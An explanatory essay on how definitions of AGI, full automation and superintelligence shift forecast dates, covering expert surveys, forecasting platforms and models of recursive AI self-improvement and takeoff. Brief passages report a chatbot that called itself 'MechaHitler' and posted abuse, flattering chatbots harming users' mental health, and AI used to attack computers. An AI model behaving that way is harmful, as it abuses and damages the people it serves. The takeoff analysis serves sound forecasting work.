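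A malaria cure developed with an AI that had only one user would eventually reach millions of people, but they would be using the drug, not the AI.

Any date given for ubiquitous integration depends on the standard used. China's percentages mainly measure how widely AI is used, Weiser's standard requires it to be deeply integrated, and Karnofsky's concerns its effects. AI could meet these standards decades apart, or meet one and never the others.

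### Could AI be everywhere and change little?

AI could spread throughout society without making the economy much more productive, and it would then seem odd to call it fully developed merely because everyone had it. If progress had stopped with software that writes passable letters, that software might still be in every office and on every phone within twenty years, with only a slight gain in productivity. Computers are a partial precedent. They kept spreading, but as Krugman recalls, the productivity boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early.

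Weiser's standard excludes some of these cases, since a program can be on every phone without becoming part of how people live. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an office that adds a chatbot to its old routine has reached only early adoption, because adaptation requires changing the routine. They also explain weak results by arguing that earlier technologies have already captured much of the available gain, so AI often speeds up work that was not limiting output. For example, a hospital that writes referral letters in seconds will not treat more patients if it has too few operating theatres.

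Karnofsky's definition deals with the objection most simply, because AI that changes little is not transformative however many people use it. But all these replies weaken an advantage of counting users, which was supposed to make ubiquity easier to observe than intelligence. Once the endpoint also requires reorganisation or a large effect, observers can no longer date it by counting users, and they may disagree about whether it has arrived, just as they do about AGI. AI Plus still relies on a number, so the objection applies to it most directly.

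Productivity figures can also understate AI's effect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that flattering chatbots can do to some users' mental health. An AI that changed friendship or childhood would matter a great deal even if it left output unchanged. Anyone who wants to say when AI changed society has to choose which effects to count.

### Could AI change the world before it is widespread?

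The opposite objection is that ubiquity may come too late to be a useful endpoint. The atomic bomb changed world politics when only one country had it. A small group with a very capable AI might have a comparable effect by breaking into other countries' computers or by automating the research that produces better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this confuses capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They also doubt that one group could keep a lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in private companies, have the technical knowledge, and methods spread quickly between countries. A lead of a few months would matter little if the benefits took decades to arrive.

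They also expect people to be careful, because companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight and regulators can add to those reasons. They predict that safety rules will continue to keep diffusion slow where mistakes are serious, as with medical devices.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disputes this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He cites the social network X, which released what he describes as an untested update to its built-in chatbot. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The episode is good evidence that a company may release AI recklessly to a huge audience, but weaker evidence about medicine, where a hospital, a regulator and an insurer can each refuse it.

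Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is more convincing about benefits than about harm. A hospital needs the cooperation of its staff and patients, and often legal permission, before AI can improve treatment, while someone using AI to attack the hospital's computers needs none of these. Defenders can limit the damage by securing the computers, as the distinction between capability and power suggests, but they have to do so before such AI is common.

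The two also accept that AI could have some sudden effects if it repeatedly improved itself, even if its wider diffusion stayed slow, and they want early warning systems for such self-improvement. In a footnote to the September guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the machine.

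As with Good's intelligence explosion, the development to watch for would be self-improvement rather than AGI. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly advises people who expect a sudden change to drop the term "AGI" and name the development they think would cause that change, such as the full automation of AI research. One company could automate its AI research fully before most of the world's hospitals had adopted AI.

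## How much the choice of definition moves the forecast date

To measure how far the definition alone moves a forecast, a researcher would ask the same people about several definitions at the same time, but few surveys do this. Most published dates come from different groups answering different questions, so a gap between two dates can reflect the definitions, the forecasters or both.

### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

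The best evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace led the surveys, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before.

The team asked each group of participants about a different endpoint, assigning people to the groups at random. One group of 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than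 people can. The team told both groups to ignore anything that favours humans simply for being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
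| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2024 come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026). AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out. The team received 2,052 replies, about one for every ten invitations, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled.

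In all four rounds, the researchers' combined forecasts put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI, even though it should arrive no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

### Why full automation of labor gets a later date

Survey participants had to say when machines could do every job, whether or not any employer used them. The gap of decades therefore can't be due to slow adoption, such as hospitals employing surgeons long after a machine could replace them. Sarma and colleagues do read the survey as including adoption in their RAND review, where they write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

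Sarma and colleagues also compare the FAOL date with the looser of their two definitions of HLMI, "most human professions", which comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The looser definition doesn't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts asked about every task. If it had asked about most professions, the gap could just be the time between automating most jobs and automating the last few.

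Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the difference. They write that, to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it looks like a framing effect, in which people's answers depend on how a question is posed. They suggest two possible contributors. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by first asking the HLMI group to name a task that would be among the last to be automated.

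The AI blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that participants may expect people to bar machines from at least one job, or expect someone to go on doing some work. Those participants would have been forecasting adoption, although the team had asked them not to. This is possible, since people do skim instructions, and RAND's description would then be true of what some participants had in mind, though still wrong about the question itself.

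The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 are therefore mostly an effect of the questionnaire, not an estimate of how long society will take to adopt human-level machines.

The size of the gap also depends on which probability a reader picks. The combined forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. The gap is 69 years at 50% and centuries at 80%, though the gap at 80% results more from the arithmetic than from anything about AI.

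### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Participants also gave different dates for the same endpoint depending on the form of the question. Half of them stated the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half stated the chance that it would happen within each of three fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI). Grace and colleagues found that people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away, although a person with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way.

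*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also shows the effect in the raw answers. Among participants who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

The same difference appeared in forecasts for one specific job, retail salesperson, so the vagueness of "every task" is not the cause. The median answer from people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance of automating that job by 2043. About 85% of the people who gave years expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner.

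Researchers with the same definition, evidence and kind of training can give forecasts for HLMI that differ by 17 years, depending on the form of the question. A gap of that size between two surveys is weak evidence that the respondents' beliefs differ, unless both surveys used the same form.

The researchers' experience of their own fields favours the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked them how far their field had moved towards human level since they joined it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the combined HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. This check is crude because each person judged only one field and the calculation ignores any acceleration, but it gives some reason to take the HLMI dates more seriously.

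### Turning the answers into one date

A headline year such as 2047 also depends on how the analysts combine thousands of answers. They cannot simply average the years, because a few participants gave enormous numbers. When participants named the year by which FAOL would have a 50% chance of happening, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away.

Grace and colleagues instead drew a smooth curve through each participant's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The HLMI average reaches 50% in 2047. This method limits the influence of the enormous numbers, but it makes high probabilities hard to reach. If seven of ten experts were certain that machines would be able to do every job by 2100, and the other three were certain that they never would, the average would stay at 70% from 2100 onwards and never reach 80%. The real answers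 are less extreme, but on Adamczewski's figures the FAOL average doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers to take the middle probability for each year, which in the imaginary group would reach 100% in 2100. He also treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pools the answers, giving each version equal weight. This is how his result compares with the original method:

| Chance | Original method, HLMI | Original method, FAOL | Adamczewski's pooled forecast |
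|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for an even chance of FAOL is six years earlier than the published one.)

He pools the answers partly because readers have been choosing between them. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and 13 gave neither. Readers who know the survey through the six will think AI researchers expect machines to surpass people around the middle of this century, and won't know that another group from the same sample gave a date in the next century.

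Pooling corrects that impression, but the participants as a group did not believe in the 2073 date. It depends on weighting the two questions equally, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the middle probability is better than the average. For FAOL, he finds that answers about 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so few people gave an answer close to any middle value.

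In a footnote he allows that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. That description seems right for the date of full automation. Many participants had probably never worked out a date before taking the survey, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. The spread of answers is more useful to a planner than the headline year. In the pooled data, a quarter of participants gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

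### Metaculus's two kinds of general AI

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about AGI, each with a concrete definition. Written resolution criteria set the conditions for deciding whether the forecast event has happened.

- "Weakly general" AI is a single system that can pass a text conversation test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after a limited amount of practice.
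- The "first general AI system" has to survive the longer conversation test and assemble the model Ferrari described earlier. It must also answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in interviews.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system, a little over four years apart. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, but the two groups may differ because forecasters choose which questions to answer.

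Neither of Metaculus's definitions of AGI, weak or strong, requires a system to do a person's job. A machine could assemble the model Ferrari and pass every exam and still be unable to run a hospital ward for a week. Sarma and colleagues argue that a platform has to pick conditions someone can check, which narrows the target and usually makes it easier to hit, so platform dates tend to be earlier than survey dates. They also report that Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shift of about 37 years is far larger than the four years that now separate the forecasts for the weak and strong definitions.

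### One panel, several questions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel several questions in April and May 2026, which makes the answers easier to compare. Its experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI comes this century. The definition was demanding because it required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation.

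The same experts gave AI an average 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2039. In their forecasts, an effect as large as electricity's therefore becomes more likely than not by 2040 at the latest, at least ten years before their date for AGI. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, with a 65.5% chance of an effect that large by 2040 and a median date of 2047 for AGI.

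This is one of the cleanest cases of a definition moving a date, because the forecasters stay the same.

It is unknown how much a looser or stricter definition of AGI would have changed the panel's answer, because the institute's article gives only one set of dates. The article's footnote also defines AGI differently from its main text, so a reader who quotes the footnote with the year 2050 may be attaching the date to an event the panel did not forecast.

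The institute also asked when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's tests determine when the milestone is reached, which leaves little room for rival definitions, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public mainly reflects different beliefs about AI progress.

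Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller poll, by the news site Cybernews, that also asked the same people about two endpoints. The poll surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 6% said the same of superintelligence, defined as far exceeding the best human experts in a wide range of fields. That 6% is only about six people, and some of them may have been using the word loosely.

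### When the harder endpoint gets the earlier date

Sentinel, a forecasting team, asked its members when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Its bulletin first gave a median of 2039, which still circulates, but Sentinel has since corrected it to 2031. The five forecasters' individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

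Superintelligence in this sense is much harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet Sentinel's date for it is 19 years earlier. The definitions cannot explain this gap, since the harder goal should have the later date. Part of the gap comes from Sentinel's assumption that nothing interrupts progress, and the rest presumably comes from differences between the forecasters. Sentinel had only five, so its median depends on the middle forecaster's answer. If the person who said 2031 had said 2037, the median would have been 2037.

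A reader suggested that Sentinel define superintelligence more precisely, and said that their own median forecast could range from a few years to a few centuries away depending on the wording. A team member replied that for a regular bulletin it made little sense "to sweat the operationalization much". The two may be picturing different rates of progress, as the example below shows.

This table sorts the comparisons by what changes and what stays the same:

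| Comparison | Forecasters | Definition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | Random groups from one sample | Tasks or occupations | 69 years |
| HLMI, asking for years or for probabilities | Random groups from one sample | Same | 17 years |
| An electricity-sized effect and AGI | Same panel of experts | Different | At least 10 years |
| Metaculus's weak and strong questions | Same platform, perhaps different people | Different | 4 years |
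| AGI, experts and superforecasters | Different | Same | 3 years |
| Eight-hour software tasks, public and superforecasters | Different | Same | 9 years |
| The institute's AGI and Sentinel's superintelligence | Different | Different | 19 years, with the harder endpoint first |

When forecasts come from different people and use different definitions, it is very hard to tell how much each difference affects the date. Newspaper articles that list the predictions of well-known people usually have this problem.

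FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which is more careful than most such lists, charts how 15 forecasters' median dates changed between 2023 and April 2026. The forecasters include Dario Amodei, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI 2027 co-authors and the Metaculus community. The chart applies one definition to all of them: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans." The author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters. It clearly is for Metaculus, whose strong question includes a physical task, assembling a model car.

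The chart is therefore an unreliable guide to who expects AI sooner than whom. It is better evidence of how each forecaster's view has changed, provided that each kept to one definition. Most forecasters who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, including Amodei and the Metaculus community. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier, a shift that differences between forecasters' definitions cannot explain.

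### One belief about progress, several dates

A definition can move a date by a decade even when nobody misreads anything. Imagine a forecaster who believes that the share of human tasks AI can do follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. For the year *t*, she puts the share at

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (*t* − 2027)))

The share is 50% in 2027, and the rate of 0.5 a year controls how steeply it climbs. Both numbers are invented. To find the year in which the share reaches some level *p*, she turns the formula round:

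*t* = 2027 + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / 0.5

For 90% of tasks, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 9, the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing by 0.5 gives 4.4 years after 2027. The table rounds each result to the nearest year and adds a second column for a forecaster who expects progress at half the rate:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Rate of 0.5 a year | Rate of 0.25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2027 | 2027 |
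| 90% | 2031 | 2036 |
| 99% | 2036 | 2045 |
| 99.9% | 2041 | 2055 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

The first forecaster's date for AGI is 2031 if AGI means doing 90% of tasks, and about 2041 if it means 99.9%. The gap of about ten years comes entirely from the definition. Someone who heard the two dates from different people might assume that one was an optimist and the other a sceptic.

Near the top of the curve, cutting the share of tasks AI cannot do to a tenth of its former size takes nearly five years at the faster rate and more than nine at the slower one. The choice of definition therefore moves the date more for people who expect slow progress. Someone who expects much faster progress than either column shows can treat reaching 90% and reaching 99.9% as almost the same event. That may be why precise wording seemed unimportant to Sentinel, where three of the five forecasters had medians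 of 2030 or 2031, but very important to the reader who could imagine a gap of centuries.

The study of paid work by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough idea of a realistic rate. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' failure rate fell from roughly 40% to below 30% in five quarters, a pace that halves it about every three years. Going from 10% failures to 0.1% takes between six and seven halvings, which would take about 20 years at that pace. This extends the trend well beyond the measured data, and a success rate on sample tasks is not quite the same as the share of tasks AI can do. But it suggests that the ten-year gap in the example is, if anything, too short.

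Progress on the last tasks may not be smooth. They might be hard for new reasons, which would widen the gap further, or AI might be improving itself by then, which would narrow it.

The bottom row of the table matters for definitions that require "every task", as HLMI does. A logistic curve never reaches 100%. The list of human tasks is finite, so machines might one day be able to do them all, but the date would depend on the task that is hardest to automate. Some participants in the AI Impacts survey may have given the year when the exceptions stop mattering, perhaps at about 99% of tasks, while others took the definition literally and gave the year when no exceptions remain. If the warm-up questions led the FAOL group to the literal reading, that could account for some of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, though 69 years is a large gap to explain this way.

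### Disagreements that a shared definition leaves in place

People would still disagree about dates even if they all adopted one definition. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to whether developers can reach AGI by giving present methods more computing power and data. People who think so tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think developers also need new ideas give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, depending on how new the ideas have to be.

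Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, where every participant had the same definition of AGI, 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Rewording the definition would not make these people agree on a date, although the progress of the next few models might.

Experts can disagree just as widely about events that are much easier to define than AGI. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward for a solution. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of them by 2040, in which a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Mathematicians have well-established ways of deciding whether a proof is correct, so confusion about what was being forecast can explain very little of that disagreement.

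Definitions also matter when people have to act on a forecast. In 2024 RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants recommended policies for the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. They don't separate the two influences, so the exercises don't show how much the definition alone contributed.

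People who expect AGI in the same year could still prepare for different things if they define it differently. For example, two health officials might both expect AGI in 2032. One means software that can do most of a hospital's office work, so she starts planning to retrain the clerks. The other means a system that can get past any security team's defenses, so he wants to disconnect the hospital's ventilators from the internet.

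## How long from AGI to superintelligence

The choice between AGI and superintelligence as the endpoint hardly changes a forecast's date if superintelligence follows AGI within months, but shifts it by decades if superintelligence takes that much longer. Researchers disagree about how long the gap will be, mainly because they disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research.

### One AGI date and three gaps

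Suppose AGI arrives in 2032. That autumn a student starts medical school, and she needs twelve years to become a specialist.

| Gap | Superintelligence arrives | The student by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | Has finished her first year |
| 5 years | 2037 | Is about to start work as a junior doctor |
| 20 years | 2052 | Has been a specialist for eight years |

A medical student's lessons in working with human-level machines could serve her for much of her career if the gap between AGI and superintelligence is twenty years. If it is one year, AI far better than any doctor could exist before she treats a patient, and those lessons may be out of date before she can use them.

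A short gap between AGI and superintelligence is also small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's middle range for AGI is 2039 to 2065. A one-year gap would give nearly the same range for superintelligence, but a twenty-year gap would move it to 2059–2085.

The length of the gap depends on how a forecaster defines AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues measure from when a machine matches the median human at most mental tasks to when a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. The AI Futures Project starts later, with a machine that matches the top experts at virtually everything, and compares its superintelligence with the best individuals instead of whole research fields. A gap of five years under Genewein and colleagues' definitions could therefore be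 one year under the AI Futures Project's.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The main argument for a short gap is a feedback loop:

1. Companies give AI systems part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. They can copy these systems, so the research effort grows much faster than it could through hiring. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*
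3. The extra research finds better algorithms, which need less computing power to reach the same level of ability.
4. With those algorithms, the same chips can train a more capable system or run more copies of the old one. The new system then takes over more of the research.

A loop like this can exist without causing an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. That requires each round of improvement to produce a larger one.

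Suppose researchers make their algorithms 10% more efficient, and the improved AI then finds another 5%. If each round is half the size of the last, later rounds add 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, for a total gain of about 20%. If the second round instead adds 12% and the ratio holds, the third adds more than 14% and the gains keep growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this idea as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The process grows when the number is above one and dies down when it is below.

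The mathematics can produce startling curves. Many models make the rate of progress proportional to the current level of ability, *A*, raised to a power:

rate of progress = *k* × *A*^*r*

Ability grows exponentially if *r* is 1 and would become infinite in a finite time if *r* is greater than 1. For example, with *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting level of 1, ability reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and would become infinite after one year.

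In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to literally reach infinity, since some limit would intervene first. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. He argues that what matters is the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to build its successor. If the first AI takes six months, and each successor takes half as long as the last, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into one year. If every generation needs at least a month, for instance because training takes that long, only four fit.

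The phrase "intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time, while GovAI uses it for years of progress compressed into months or less. GovAI's version is enough to make the gap between AGI and superintelligence short, so a forecaster can expect a short gap without expecting ability to become infinite.

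### What could break the loop

AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this would slow them down is unknown, because the only attempt to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive.

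Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Past improvements have tended to help large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, an automated laboratory could discover better algorithms but have to wait until someone builds a data centre large enough to use them.

Ideas also become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite research finding that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they note that a company could multiply its AI researchers by 18 far faster than it could train people. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, 18 times as many AI researchers would cost no more to run after about fifteen months. The added AI researchers could do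 the extra thinking, but the research would still need experiments.

Some improvements have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, no matter how capable the AI rewriting it is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress is rapid until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

The loop also needs a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. This is easy when the goal is faster code, but hard for medical judgment or long-term planning, especially once the system is better than the people checking it. AI might therefore become superhuman at research on algorithms, mathematics and programming while improving slowly at everything else. Superintelligence could then still be years away, even after rapid gains in these narrower abilities.

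Even if the self-improvement loop broke, the gap would not be infinite, because companies could still run more copies of an AGI. Suppose a company can afford to run 1,000 copies in 2032. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it can run 100 million in 2037. Genewein and colleagues' more cautious estimate is fourfold growth a year, which assumes that spending on chips stops growing and only the chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, the company could run about a million copies in 2037. A million AGIs that cooperated well might outperform a whole research field, so a gap of around five years is plausible even without an intelligence explosion. The gap would be much longer if the copies cooperated badly or shared a weakness that adding more copies could not fix.

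### Davidson's takeoff model

An influential early model of this process is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. "Takeoff" usually refers instead to the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

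His model assumes that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. It estimates how much developers would need for AI to do 20% of tasks and how much for 100%, then simulates how quickly they would get from the first amount to the second. Better chips, better algorithms and more spending on chips all increase effective compute. As AI does more tasks, it also speeds up the research that improves chips and algorithms, so AI can master the last tasks faster than the first.

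Davidson's median for this stretch was about three years. The stretch ends at AI that can do every cognitive task, so on most definitions those three years come before AGI and are not the gap between AGI and superintelligence. But if AI is already doing most AI research by the time AGI arrives, the loop will be running at close to full speed, and the gap that follows is likely to be shorter than if the loop started only at AGI.

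### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project divides the route to superintelligence into narrower steps:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
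| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and ASI follows nine months later, in December. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the project estimated that real progress had run at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also considered a pace of 60%, which would mean early 2028.

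The project's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

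The answer is sensitive to the starting figures. If AI now makes programmers only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 28 months. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, it gives about three and a half years.

This update also made the project's modelled takeoff somewhat slower. The earlier version had ignored the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which is the kind of limit on generation time that Ord describes. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, further adjusted the time between the automated coder and AI that dominates top experts. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for delays the model leaves out. He also thinks a gap of more than five years would be quite unlikely if the model included AI's help in designing and making chips.

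Halstead's forecast for the automated coder has a wider range. He gives a 60% chance that it exists by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. For someone with his views, the uncertainty about when the loop starts is larger than the likely gap between the later milestones, so the choice between AGI and superintelligence as the endpoint matters less than for a forecaster who expects slow progress.

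All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A government that stopped companies from training larger models, or a company that paused on its own, would lengthen the gap without proving the model wrong.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's present strength and found it "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

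- How much better algorithms get when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- How much the score rises when algorithms improve. It rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.
- How much research effort grows with each point on the index, which nobody has measured.

The product has to exceed 1, and 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's best model of February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if that were true and all of the gain came over those 16 points, it would be only about 9% a point, compounded.

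The same formula shows what other estimates of the speed-up over those 16 points would imply:

| Speed-up in AI research | Basis for the figure | Size of each round compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of a METR survey of technical workers | 14% |
| 2 times | High end of the METR survey | 28% |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's engineers | 56% |
| About 12 times | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 100% |

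At 56%, feedback would more than double the eventual effect of each new discovery, so a feedback loop can have a large effect even if it does not sustain itself. The true figure is probably lower, because workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and experiments don't run faster just because people work faster.

This estimate is better evidence about 2026 than about the years after AGI. It averages over a period when people still made most of the decisions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. By most definitions, an AGI could do the parts of the research that still need people. The time from AGI to superintelligence would then depend mainly on chips, experiments and diminishing returns, for which the evidence is weakest.

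### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure warrants some caution. The company has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, each project would take 74% of its former time, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the time by half. The remaining 74% of the work may also be harder.

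Tests of AI systems that improve other AI systems show faster change. PostTrainBench gives an AI a freely available model and scores how much the AI improves it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the best score was 9.9% in September 2025 and 23.2% when the test came out in March 2026. By August, Locus, a system that uses Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. Part of the rise came from Locus's software, since Opus 5 scored 34.1% without it. The test also gives quick, clear scores, and one would expect automated research to do best on tasks like that.

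*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, so they have better information. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors have high expectations. The sample is too small and not random enough to show what the field as a whole believes.

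Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Later evidence weakens this objection somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But choosing well between the next steps in a project is easier than inventing a new approach to AI.

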